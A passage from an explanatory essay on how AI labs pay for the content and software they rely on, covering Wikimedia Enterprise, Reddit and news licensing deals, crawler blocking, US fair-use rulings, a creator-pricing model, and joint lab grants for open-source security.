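Khattar and Kostakis think the contracts look uncomfortably close to enclosure, the fencing-off of shared land for private profit. They consider payment for heavy use the least a company owes, but they object to payments that come from a few firms, on terms that outsiders can't see, without real oversight by the volunteers. A firm that supplies enough of the budget can influence the Foundation just by hinting that it might leave.

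The Foundation's main answer is the 30% ceiling. Even without it, the danger is small at present, because if Google paid the whole 8.3 million, its departure would cost the Foundation 4% of its revenue. The ceiling is less reassuring for the future because it applies to all customers together, so a single company could provide the entire 30%. Khattar and Kostakis propose a limit for each company and each industry instead. They would also reserve the income for contributors and underfunded language editions, and charge AI firms a commons levy.

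In response to concerns about secrecy, the Foundation says it reviews every paying customer for human rights risks and tells its board in advance about large or unusual contracts. It prefers to name its customers but lets them stay anonymous, as it does with donors and readers. Anonymity is reasonable for a reader in a country that punishes people for what they look up, but a trillion-dollar company's need for it is less clear.

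Anonymity also makes it harder for labs to put pressure on competitors that pay little or nothing, a drawback the Foundation's reply leaves out. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, students could punish free riders because they saw what each member of the group had given. Labs would likewise need to know whether a competitor pays, and how much. Because the public list may be incomplete and the amounts are not published, a lab that pays nothing can stay silent, and one that pays very little can point to its name on the list.

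Some also complain that ordinary donors subsidise the labs. Enterprise exists partly to address this, since donors don't need to cover the cost of a company's heavy use if the company pays for it. But donors still help cover the cost of abusive requests that get through, and of crawlers from labs that use the public servers without a contract.

### The dispute over the Foundation's reserves

A lab could reasonably ask why it should pay if the Foundation is already rich. Complaints about the Foundation's wealth predate the December 2026 row over the British donation appeal. In 2022 an article in Slate's Future Tense section traced its net assets from about $57,000 in 2004 to $180 million in 2020. The Endowment reached its first goal of $100 million in 2021, about five years early. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales and Maryana Iskander, then the Foundation's chief executive, defended reserves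 that would cover 12 to 18 months of costs.

By that standard the Foundation is now slightly over the top of the range. The $328 million in assets that critics cite is about 19 months of its $208.6 million budget. Assets can overstate reserves because they can include equipment and other things that a nonprofit can't spend quickly. But the Endowment has been a separate organisation with its own accounts since 2023, so if the $328 million covers only the Foundation, the Endowment's money is additional. According to IBTimes UK, the Foundation replied in the recent dispute that it needs continuing support from readers to pay for infrastructure, security and automated traffic.

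Reserves that cover a year and a half of spending are sensible for a site that governments and politicians attack and whose search traffic is shrinking. They do weaken the argument that Wikipedia will go offline without an AI lab's money, but not the argument that a heavy user should pay for what it uses, because that doesn't depend on Wikipedia's finances.

It is harder to know how much an extra dollar from a lab would help Wikimedia. The Foundation calls Enterprise a way to rely less on donation banners, and also promises that small donations will remain its main source of money. If it used the labs' money to show fewer banners, it would lose some of those donations. Andreoni and Payne found a 72% rate of crowding out among charities. If donations to Wikipedia fell by that share of the $3.9 million profit from Enterprise, it would be only about $1.1 million better off. Nobody has measured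 the effect for Wikimedia, and there is no sign of it so far in its revenue, which reached a record in the same year.

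## Licensing deals and the power to exclude

Wikimedia Enterprise can charge only for delivery because anyone may copy the articles for free, but an owner who can refuse access can charge for the content itself. Suppose again that a source needs $100 million to survive and its survival is worth $40 million to each of five labs. If the owner can lock out any lab that doesn't pay, it can ask each lab for $25 million. Refusing would save a lab $25 million but lose it $40 million in value, so each lab pays, and four payments are enough to keep the source going. Exclusion makes the source a club good, so no lab can free-ride on it.

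Exclusion also makes rivalry less of an obstacle. A donation to a shared source helps the donor's competitors, which was enough to deter a lab at 15% rivalry, but buying access helps them very little because they have to buy their own. Rivalry could instead lead a lab to pay to keep the others out. With these figures, exclusive access is worth at most $64 million to one lab: the $40 million it gains, plus 15% of the $160 million its four rivals would otherwise gain. Selling to all five could bring in up to $200 million, so the owner would rather sell to everyone.

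### What labs have paid

Reddit, a discussion site whose users write nearly everything for free, made the best-known deals. In 2023 it decided to charge for bulk access to its posts, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit should not give the value of those posts to the largest companies for free. When it filed to go public in early 2024, Reddit disclosed data contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year.

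| Seller | Buyer | Year signed | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | 2024 | About $60 million a year | Live access to posts, including for training |
| Reddit | OpenAI | 2024 | Not published | Live access to posts, for ChatGPT and other products |
| Stack Overflow | Google and OpenAI, separately | 2024 | Not published | Questions and answers through a paid API |
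| News Corp | OpenAI | 2024 | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | Current and archived articles |
| The New York Times | Amazon | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Articles and recipes, for training and for Amazon's assistant Alexa |

The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported the prices of the two news deals. The terms given here are those at signing, and the first Reddit contracts have expired or are close to expiring.

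Google agreed to pay Reddit about seven times as much per year as all 13 Wikimedia Enterprise customers together paid in the year to June 2025. Part of the gap may be due to content, since Reddit has opinions and product advice that an encyclopedia leaves out. But AI systems cite both sites heavily, and Reddit can cut off a buyer that stops paying, while Wikipedia cannot.

Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts and give the company a non-exclusive licence. Stack Overflow's answers carry a share-alike licence that already allows commercial reuse. Both companies mainly sell convenient and reliable access, and they can threaten to block developers who don't pay. News Corp and The New York Times own most of what they publish, so they can also sell permission to copy it.

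### What reaches the people who wrote it

Reddit's contracts pay nothing to the people who wrote the posts. Reddit expected at least $66.4 million from the contracts in 2024, and about 73 million people used the site on an average day, so an equal split among those users would have given each about 91 cents.

Stack Overflow paid its contributors nothing from its May 2024 contract with OpenAI, and some tried to delete or deface their best answers in protest. The company restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Its income from licensing deals can pay for servers and moderation staff, but it has not reversed the site's loss of new questions.

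Writers do better where they have a contract or a union. Le Monde agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its AI licensing income. In 2024 HarperCollins, a book publisher that News Corp owns, offered authors $2,500 per title, half of a $5,000 fee for a three-year licence, and let each author refuse. Salaried journalists also benefit indirectly if the money keeps their newsroom open, but volunteers have no salary to protect.

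### How a site shuts out a crawler

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages a site wants crawlers to leave alone. Its rules apply to crawlers by name, so a site can admit Google's search crawler and turn away OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. The file is only a request that a crawler can ignore, and rules for named crawlers don't cover new ones the site owner hasn't heard of.

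The law can give such a request more force. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine text they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved that right. For text published online, the reservation must be machine-readable. No US statute gives robots.txt that role.

A content delivery network, which stores copies of websites and passes traffic to them, can enforce a website's refusal to be crawled. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It sees requests to millions of sites, so it can recognise a crawler by its behaviour even under a false name, though some still get through. Google's crawler was harder to block because Google used it for both ordinary search and AI Overviews. A site that blocked it would also have disappeared from the search results.

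Cloudflare also introduced pay-per-crawl, at first for a small test group. When a crawler requests a page, the server returns the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The crawler can repeat the request with a note accepting the price. Cloudflare then delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site. The site owner can let some crawlers in free, charge others and block the rest.

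Charging per request suits retrieval better than training. At half a cent a page, a lab that copies a million-page site to train a model pays $5,000 once and can keep the copy for good, while a company whose chatbot fetches fresh pages to answer questions pays for every fetch.

Machine-readable licences are meant to get around this. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit, Yahoo and others backed in September 2025, lets a site attach terms to its robots.txt file. A site can ask for credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI answer draws on the page. The per-answer fee would charge for use instead of copying, but only the AI company knows when its system has used a page, so the site has to trust the company's count. Crawlers can also ignore these terms, just as they can ignore the rest of robots.txt.

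### Training and fair use in American courts

Copyright would let owners exclude AI developers without having to detect their crawlers. In the United States, this power depends on fair use, the rule that some copying needs no permission. Of the four factors courts weigh, the two that have mattered most for AI are the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original. On purpose, a use that is very different from the original ("transformative") counts in the copier's favour.

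Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on copyrighted books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Judge Chhabria found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books highly transformative, so the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. Meta had also used pirated copies, so the two judges treated similar facts differently. Chhabria stressed that better evidence could have changed the result.

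Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 before fees for each of some 480,000 books. Authors usually share this payment with their publishers. Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the official website for claimants, gives 20 July 2026 as the date of final approval and the week of 23 November as the expected date of the first payments, about 70% of each award. An appeal is under way, but it concerns which law firms share the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

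The settlement is the largest sum that writers have won from an AI company, but it is a poor guide to what training data costs, because Anthropic paid for how it got the books and received no licence for future training. Under Alsup's ruling, a lab can buy one used copy of each book and scan it for training. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review that ruling.

Appeals courts have since decided two other AI cases. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over code they had published under open-source licences, most of which require credit. They claimed that an AI coding model had removed copyright information. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the dismissal of those claims, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports. The ruling makes it harder to enforce credit through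 the part of copyright law that bans removing such information.

On 29 September the Third Circuit ruled against an AI developer in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Ross had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross and took many of the questions in them from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The judges held that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. They noted that Ross's system was not generative and only returned passages from existing court opinions, so the decision does not settle the question for chatbots.

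Licensing deals have become evidence in these disputes. If labs already pay for training data, a lab that takes it for free deprives the owner of a fee, and a court may count that as market harm. The district court in the Ross case found harm to a potential market of this kind, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, now argues in the New York Times case that such markets are robust. Matthew Sag, a law professor, disagrees in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), arguing that owners have no right to control markets for transformative uses, that a licence to gain access or avoid a lawsuit doesn't establish a wider market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

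The Reddit contracts support Sag's point about access, because Reddit doesn't own the posts. News Corp's deal is harder to classify, because it gave OpenAI permission, archived articles and freedom from a lawsuit. A lab hoping to win on fair use therefore has a reason to present its deals as payments for access. Every deal that a court treats as a training licence makes it more likely that the lab's competitors will have to pay too.

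*The New York Times* case, one of a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, could settle more of this. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he allowed 56 outside briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Trump administration had already filed a brief supporting OpenAI, arguing that AI training is generally fair use (Insurance Journal, 2026, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*). Its view does not bind the court. In California, the judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

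### Wikimedia's position in the case

The Wikimedia Foundation's brief, one of the 56, supports neither side. The Foundation agrees with OpenAI that training was probably fair use and with the publishers that retrieval probably was not. It also argues, as Rijo reports, that copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a "use" under copyright law. The publishers want to hold OpenAI liable for that first copy.

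The Foundation treats retrieval differently because retrieval copies passages from a page into the chatbot's prompt. If chatbots had to give credit and share adaptations, as Wikipedia's licence requires, the site might gain readers and editors but not much money. The volunteers own the copyright in what they write, so the Foundation cannot sell exemptions from the licence.

If training is fair use, it needs no licence, so a lab that trains on Wikipedia would owe no credit and could keep its model closed. The copyright blog Copyhype points out that Creative Commons licences depend on the same exclusive rights as other copyright licences. It argues that courts should treat the burden scraping puts on open institutions as a factor against fair use, and cites a survey of 66 open-access repositories. More than 90% had seen AI bots scraping their sites, and about two-thirds of those had suffered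 disruptions.

The survey is good evidence of harm, but it bears more on crawling than on copyright, since a crawler can take a site down even if every page on it is in the public domain. Blocks and rate limits address that problem more directly than a court ruling on training would.

### Why separate rights may not pay creators enough

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model what a lab would pay if the owners won and it had to get permission from every creator. They conclude that creators would still put in too little effort, even if bargaining cost nothing. Farboodi and Golrezaei teach at MIT's business school, and Shahshahani teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis. Their paper is a draft, and they describe parts of it as preliminary.

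In the model, each question has one best answer, and each creator's work, or signal, equals that answer plus an error. A work's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so works with smaller typical errors are more precise. The effort required rises with the square of the precision. A single AI company offers a price per unit of precision, and each creator decides how precise to make their work. The company then combines all the works into one estimate and earns more when that estimate is more precise.

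If two people write about a new software library, each with a precision of 1, and their errors are unrelated, the combined estimate has a precision of 2. But if both relied on the same faulty manual, some of their errors coincide. For two equally good works, the combined precision is the sum of the two precisions divided by one plus the correlation between the errors. A correlation of 0.25 gives 1.6, so the second work adds only 0.6 to the first. Someone who sells the first work is therefore, in effect, also selling part of the information in the second.

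Now let the creators choose their effort. Suppose that producing a precision of *k* costs half of *k* squared, in dollars, and that the company earns a dollar for each unit of combined precision:

| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Price the company offers per unit | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Precision each creator chooses | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Precision each would choose in the best case for everyone | 1.00 | 0.80 |
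| Combined precision in the market | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Combined precision in the best case | 2.00 | 1.28 |

Overlap cuts the price by a fifth, and creators respond by doing less. But the market delivers exactly half of the best case in both columns, so overlap doesn't cause the halving. The halving happens because the company is the only buyer. To get a little more effort from a creator, it has to raise the price of every unit it buys from that creator, so it stops short of the best case.

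Farboodi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to both overlap and the buyer's power, and write that overlap makes it worse, but their formulas give a shortfall of one half at any degree of overlap. Overlap makes creators poorer, but it also lowers the ideal amount of effort in the same proportion, because a work that repeats another is worth less. The most direct remedy is more buyers. The paper's model assumes a single buyer, whereas Reddit sold the same posts to both Google and OpenAI, so the true shortfall may be less than half.

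The price formula also assumes that the company treats equal creators equally. Under the same equations, once the correlation between two creators passes about 0.29, the company does better by paying one well and the other almost nothing. Heavy overlap could therefore push some creators out of the market, while those who remain still halve their effort.

The paper's second result concerns originality. It splits each error into a shared part, such as a common prejudice or a fashion in style, and a part that belongs to the creator alone. Run-of-the-mill creators have a lot of the shared part and original ones almost none. Compared with the best case, original creators cut their effort by about half, and run-of-the-mill creators by about a fifth at most. The paper calls this an originality penalty. Original work loses more effort because it deserved much more in the first place than work that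 repeats what others say, not because the company pays a lower price per unit for it.

In the draft's model, creators would produce nothing if labs paid nothing, because the model assumes they have no other rewards, such as sales to readers. Wikipedia's volunteers have been writing without pay since 2001, so the result applies better to professional writers than to them. Farboodi and colleagues also expect AI models to deteriorate over time as original creators quit, but they have not yet proved this.

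### A collective seller

Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary that would bargain with AI companies for many creators at once, as ASCAP does for songwriters in the United States. Its first job would be to set a minimum price so that creators don't undercut each other. In the example with a correlation of 0.25, a floor of 80 cents per unit would lead both creators to put in the best-case effort. The company would then pay $1.28 for an estimate worth $1.28 to it, leaving nothing for computing costs, so an intermediary that set the floor even slightly too high would lose its customer.

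They suggest charging a low fee for each extra unit of data and a high fixed fee for access to the collection. The low fee lets labs use plenty of data, and the fixed fee supplies most of the money for creators.

The intermediary would then pay creators by a different rule from the one it uses to charge labs. Each creator would get the income that the work earned, minus a small percentage, plus a bonus that depends on how original the work is and what it cost to produce. Suppose a popular guide earns $1,000 and an original one earns $100, and each cost $150 to write. On an originality scale from 0 to 1, the popular guide scores 0.1 and the original one 0.9. The intermediary keeps 10% of the income, which is $110, and pays all of it out as bonuses:

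| | Earned from labs | After the 10% deduction | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular guide | $1,000 | $900 | $11 | $911 |
| Original guide | $100 | $90 | $99 | $189 |

Without the bonus, the second author loses $50 and probably stops writing. With it, the author makes $39.

The main difficulty is determining the scores. Farboodi and colleagues first assume that the intermediary knows how original each work is and what it cost, but they admit that this is unlikely in practice. An author could exaggerate the cost, and a strange but worthless text might score as highly original. If every creator had one vote, the popular majority could also abolish the bonus. Farboodi and colleagues consider giving more votes to creators whose work is unusual, but that would give creators even more reason to manipulate the scores. The body would also probably need an exemption from competition law,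 as existing statutory licences usually have, because it would fix prices for sellers who would otherwise compete.

### Who else gets shut out

Because a club good is not rival, keeping a user out with a price loses the value of that use and saves nothing. If the opening example also included a university group to which the source was worth $2 million, the group would go without at a price of $25 million, although its use would harm nobody. The owner could offer it a free copy, but a lab might then get the data from the university instead of paying. Owners who want to keep labs out therefore tend to restrict researchers and archives as well.

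After Reddit began charging for access to its data in 2023, the developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading the site, estimated the bill at $20 million a year and closed the app. Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an archive that many social scientists relied on, although it later set up a programme for approved researchers. In 2025 it restricted the Internet Archive's copying of the site because AI companies were collecting posts from the archived copies.

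The effect goes well beyond Reddit. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, found in 2024 that the most actively maintained sites in one widely used collection of web text had quickly restricted AI crawlers. Their robots.txt files had put more than 28% of that material fully off limits.

Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it also blocks everyone who relies on the archive. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, could hardly replace the archive with contracts at Reddit's prices. The high fixed fee that Farboodi and colleagues propose would also exclude small labs unless it rose with a lab's size. A nonprofit that gives its model away cannot spread a $60 million contract over billions of searches as Google can.

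Some large labs might even gain from stricter rules. In the Data Leverage Newsletter, Vincent points out that labs sell text too, and that competitors can train cheap models on it. Vincent imagines a lab that is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to such a model. The lab accepts rules that make it pay $3 billion for data, because the same rules stop the copying, and ends up $2 billion better off than if it had lost the contracts. Such a lab would support exclusion for reasons unrelated to maintaining the sources. A lab that has already collected the open web also loses less than a newcomer when websites restrict access.

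Vincent also argues that free sources reduce what others can charge. Wikipedia helped destroy the market for encyclopedias such as Microsoft's Encarta, and publishers that sell facts to labs now compete with it. To ease this conflict, Vincent wants to let communities keep publishing openly, and suggests explicitly permitting certain organisations, perhaps nonprofits and universities, to train on collections such as Common Crawl. Creative Commons has been working on signals that would let people who share openly state how they want AI developers to behave, but these express a preference more than a legal condition.

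An openly licensed source cannot take Reddit's route and stay open. Creative Commons licences forbid anyone who shares the content from adding terms or technical locks that restrict what the licence allows, so if the Wikimedia Foundation put Wikipedia's articles behind a contract, its first customer could lawfully republish them. In 2024 Stack Overflow tried a partial restriction, moving its free bulk download behind a login and asking people to confirm that they did not intend to train a large language model on the file. Contributors objected that their licence has no such condition. Any lab can still freely use copies of the earlier downloads, which contain more than fifteen years of answers.

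## Joint funding of open-source software

Open-source software is the clearest case of rival labs jointly paying for upkeep, even though its licences let anyone copy the code, including labs that don't pay. On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

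Two security programmes at the Linux Foundation manage the money. Alpha-Omega makes grants to projects and to the foundations behind them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) coordinates security work between companies and maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. The money will pay for tools, automation and training to help maintainers deal with a large number of security reports written wholly or partly by AI.

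Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, some of which paid for security audits and full-time engineers. AWS lists these results from 2025: the FreeBSD operating system moved to a version of the encryption library OpenSSL supported until 2030, and the Python Software Foundation improved malware detection on PyPI, the site that distributes Python packages.

AWS said its share of the new grant was $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of the total. Neither the Linux Foundation nor Google's statement on the grant, *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026), gave a breakdown. The seven named funders belong to five companies, since Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft owns GitHub, so the five may have contributed equally.

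### Cash and credits

Labs have also given separately, and much of what they give is free use of their own products:

| Date (2026) | Funder and recipient | Cash | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic, to the Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years | – |
| March | The five companies, to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million | – |
| March | GitHub, to its Secure Open Source Fund | Part of $5.5 million | The rest, for Microsoft's Azure cloud |
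| April | Anthropic, through Project Glasswing | $4 million | Up to $100 million, for its models |
| August | Anthropic, through its Defender Advantage Fund | – | $35 million, for its models |

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, for defensive security work. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the cash went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used projects. The $2.5 million is a fifth of the March grant, so it may be Anthropic's share of that grant, announced a second time. If so, the cash in the table totals $15.5 million. Otherwise, it totals $18 million. Neither total includes whatever GitHub gave.

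The credits come to as much as $135 million. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls the August programme a $35 million fund, but SecurityWeek reports that it consists of credits for Claude. The Glasswing credits cover the whole project, whose partners include Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so volunteers may never receive a large share of them.

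Credits cost a lab less to give than cash, because running a model costs it less than the list price. Suppose that a dollar of credits costs the lab 30 cents and does as much good as 80 cents in cash. At the return of 40 cents per dollar used in the contribution game, the lab gets back 32 cents, which is more than it spent. At 15% rivalry it would get back only 13 cents, though credits also win future customers. Maintainers can use credits to help write patches, but not to pay rent.

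Each project in the April 2026 session of the GitHub fund was to receive $10,000 in cash, $100,000 in Azure credits, a subscription to GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, and three weeks of security training, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. By then the fund had supported 138 projects, which found and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. Over 280,000 maintainers qualify for free GitHub services, including Copilot.

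The gift to the Python Software Foundation is broader than most. It focuses on security but also supports the foundation's core work on the language (Willison, 2026). It came three months after the foundation withdrew an application for a US government research grant.

### Bug reports that AI writes

A security report tells maintainers about a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Somebody then has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and release it. Finding a flaw used to take a skilled person days or months, which limited how many reports arrived. AI has removed most of that limit, but people still do most of the work that follows a report.

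The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, estimated that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI "slop", which volunteers spent hours checking. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, cite this as a sign of how easily produced code burdens maintainers. Proposed code changes cause the same problem. Saffron (2025), a maintainer, argues in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that AI has made code easy to write but not easy to review. AWS notes that some projects have stopped accepting outside contributions.

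Accurate reports can be an even greater burden, because maintainers can't discard them. Early in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found and validated more than 500 serious flaws in open-source projects. The models in Project Glasswing later found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to TNW (2026), and patching could not keep up. Unpatched flaws are dangerous because attackers can use similar models to find them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, says in *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* that the models are much better at finding problems than at fixing them.

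Labs profit from the use of these models while unpaid volunteers do much of the checking. When the Linux Foundation announced the grant, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said that money alone would not solve the problem. He put more hope in OpenSSF's capacity to help maintainers sort through the reports.

### Why rivals paid together

The funders' own products run on these libraries, and a flaw in one library can make a whole product unsafe. AWS calls secure open-source projects the foundation of its cloud services. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also raised the legal stakes by requiring reports of vulnerabilities since September 2026.

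That can't be the whole explanation, because companies were just as exposed to OpenSSL before 2014 and still gave it almost no funding. One difference is that the labs helped to cause the present problem, whereas no company had created the flaw in OpenSSL. A lab that announces its model has found hundreds of serious flaws in volunteers' code would look bad if it left the volunteers to fix them. It may also want the flaws fixed before its next model makes them easier to exploit.

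The companies also had a trusted intermediary in Alpha-Omega, which AWS, Google and Microsoft had backed for four years. Anthropic and OpenAI could join it without setting up a new organization or choosing among thousands of projects. Because the companies pledged together, none had to pay first and hope the others would follow.

Rivalry is probably weaker for security than for training data. Better Wikipedia articles may help a competitor's chatbot win customers, but a lab gains little when attackers break into a competitor through a library they both use. In the contribution game, the binding agreement lost money at 15% rivalry, but it would break even if each lab's return rose from 40 to 50 cents per dollar. A fix for a library that all five labs depend on could plausibly return that much.

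Finally, the sums are small enough that a company hardly needs to weigh costs against benefits. If the publicity from the March grant was worth a few million dollars to each funder, each had reason to contribute even if it gained nothing from the upkeep. The grant is therefore only weak evidence that labs would agree to share a much larger bill.

### How far the money goes

Google's reported yearly payment to Reddit was nearly five times the $12.5 million joint grant. The Linux Foundation speaks of helping hundreds of thousands of projects, but the grant would be small even if split among far fewer. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) covers 5,682 code repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. Split equally among them, the grant would come to a one-time payment of about $2,200 each, little more than OpenSSL received in a single year before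 Heartbleed.

Nobody would divide the money that way, and a security engineer at a package registry can protect thousands of projects. But established foundations also want far more than they have received. The Apache Software Foundation aims to raise $10 million for a responsible AI initiative that will run for at least three years, and started with $1.5 million from Anthropic and $250,000 from Alpha-Omega.

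Smaller companies sometimes give more in proportion to their size. Sentry, which sells software for tracking errors, raised its yearly budget for open-source maintainers and foundations from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026 (Miricioiu, 2026, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*). That is 40% of AWS's share of the March grant, though Sentry is a tiny fraction of AWS's size.

The wages employers pay for open-source work are much larger than any of these gifts. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as their employees' time. The March grant is about a sixth of one percent of that.

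### How AI could shrink open source

Security grants don't replace the other things that keep maintainers working. Koren and colleagues, who are economists, argue that AI coding tools are undermining those things. They model "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI agent writes it and chooses the open-source packages, so the person may never learn which ones it uses.

In the model, a developer bears the cost of writing a package before knowing how good it will be. Once its quality is clear, the developer publishes it only if the expected reward covers the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward can be reputation, job offers, consulting work or sales of paid extras. It grows with the number of users, and better packages attract more users.

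AI changes this in two ways. It makes packages easier to use, which also makes new ones easier to write, because developers build new software out of old. But someone who works through an agent doesn't read the documentation, report bugs or notice the paid version, so under what the paper calls the traditional business model, the maintainer gains nothing from that user.

The second effect is much larger. If 70% of use goes through AI, the cost of writing a package falls by about 12% and the average reward per user falls by 70%. With the paper's preferred values, its formulas imply that 70% fewer packages are published and that their average quality is about 5% lower. Users end up about 36% worse off, even though each remaining package is easier to use.

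Koren and colleagues also work out how much of the reward has to survive if developers are to start as many packages as before:

| Share of use through AI | Largest fall in reward per user that cheaper building can offset | What each AI user must bring in, relative to a direct user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 87% |
| 70% | 11% | 84% |
| 90% | 21% | 77% |

The paper reports only the 70% row, and the others follow from the same formula. The 84% figure applies when all of a maintainer's income depends on use. If AI users bring in nothing, 84% of income has to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and employers' wages. Below that target, developers start fewer packages than before, but open source doesn't necessarily disappear. The 84% figure falls to 72% if existing software contributes twice as much to writing new software, and rises to 88% if people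 gain less from having AI as an option.

The harm to users depends on another assumption, that people switch between direct and AI-assisted use of a package more readily than between one package and another. If the opposite were true, there would still be fewer packages, but users would gain overall. Koren and colleagues infer easy switching from how quickly people adopted coding agents. They acknowledge that people may instead have switched because the agents are very good, in which case the gains from building software more cheaply would be larger.

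### Tailwind and the download counts

The paper's main example is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Users might discover its paid products through the documentation. Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, said in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, although Tailwind was more popular than ever, and that revenue had fallen by close to 80%. Downloads kept rising while public questions about Tailwind declined.

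The example supports the idea that income need not follow use, but lost visits explain only part of the fall in revenue. If revenue had followed visits, it would have dropped by only 40%. Agents may also write for free what customers used to buy. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of organisations in which 32% of respondents said they had forgone at least one software purchase because they could build the functions with coding agents. A payment that compensated for the lost visits would not bring back those sales.

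Koren's team also ran experiments with six coding models. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* reports that packages the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that normally sustains maintainers. This evidence is broader than one company's accounts, though a download doesn't always represent a person who would otherwise have visited the project.

The supply of new packages has not shrunk as the model predicts for the long run. Malo and colleagues counted new packages each month on several registries, the sites where programmers publish them:

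| Registry | Yearly growth in new packages before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | After coding agents arrived in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 39% | 19% | 123% |

Spam or changed registry rules could explain some of the growth, although the acceleration remained when Malo and colleagues counted only packages that met a basic test, such as having a second release. It is also too early to reject Koren and colleagues' model, because maintainers may take years to give up. They expect more projects at first, while developers use AI but their users still deal with packages directly. But they expect those extra projects to remain unpublished, so the registries would not count them.

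### AI's help to maintainers

A likely reason for the mismatch is that the model includes AI's help with writing a package but not with packaging, documenting and maintaining it. In the model, the number of published packages depends on the reward per user divided by the cost of these later tasks, which stays fixed. If AI reduced both the reward and this cost by 70%, developers would publish as many packages as before. The packages' average quality would fall by about a third, but AI would make them enough easier to use that users would be as well off as before.

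Whether AI can cut maintenance costs that much is therefore a key question, and there is little evidence so far. Nesbitt found that contributors disclosed AI help in 0.48% of code changes to the critical repositories in August 2025 and in 5.32% in July 2026. Disclosure is voluntary, so true use is higher. But even rapid growth in AI use doesn't show that it saves maintainers time, because outsiders write many of the changes that maintainers have to review.

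Studies that Malo and colleagues review suggest that some of the savings are lost. Song and colleagues found that projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but needed more coordination, and He and colleagues found that an early gain in speed came with a lasting increase in code complexity. The labs have responded with better tools. AWS argues that the models that find flaws can also fix them, and GitHub offers maintainers AI help with reviewing code and sorting reports. If those tools work well, the credits in the joint effort may be worth more to maintainers than critics of the credits suggest.

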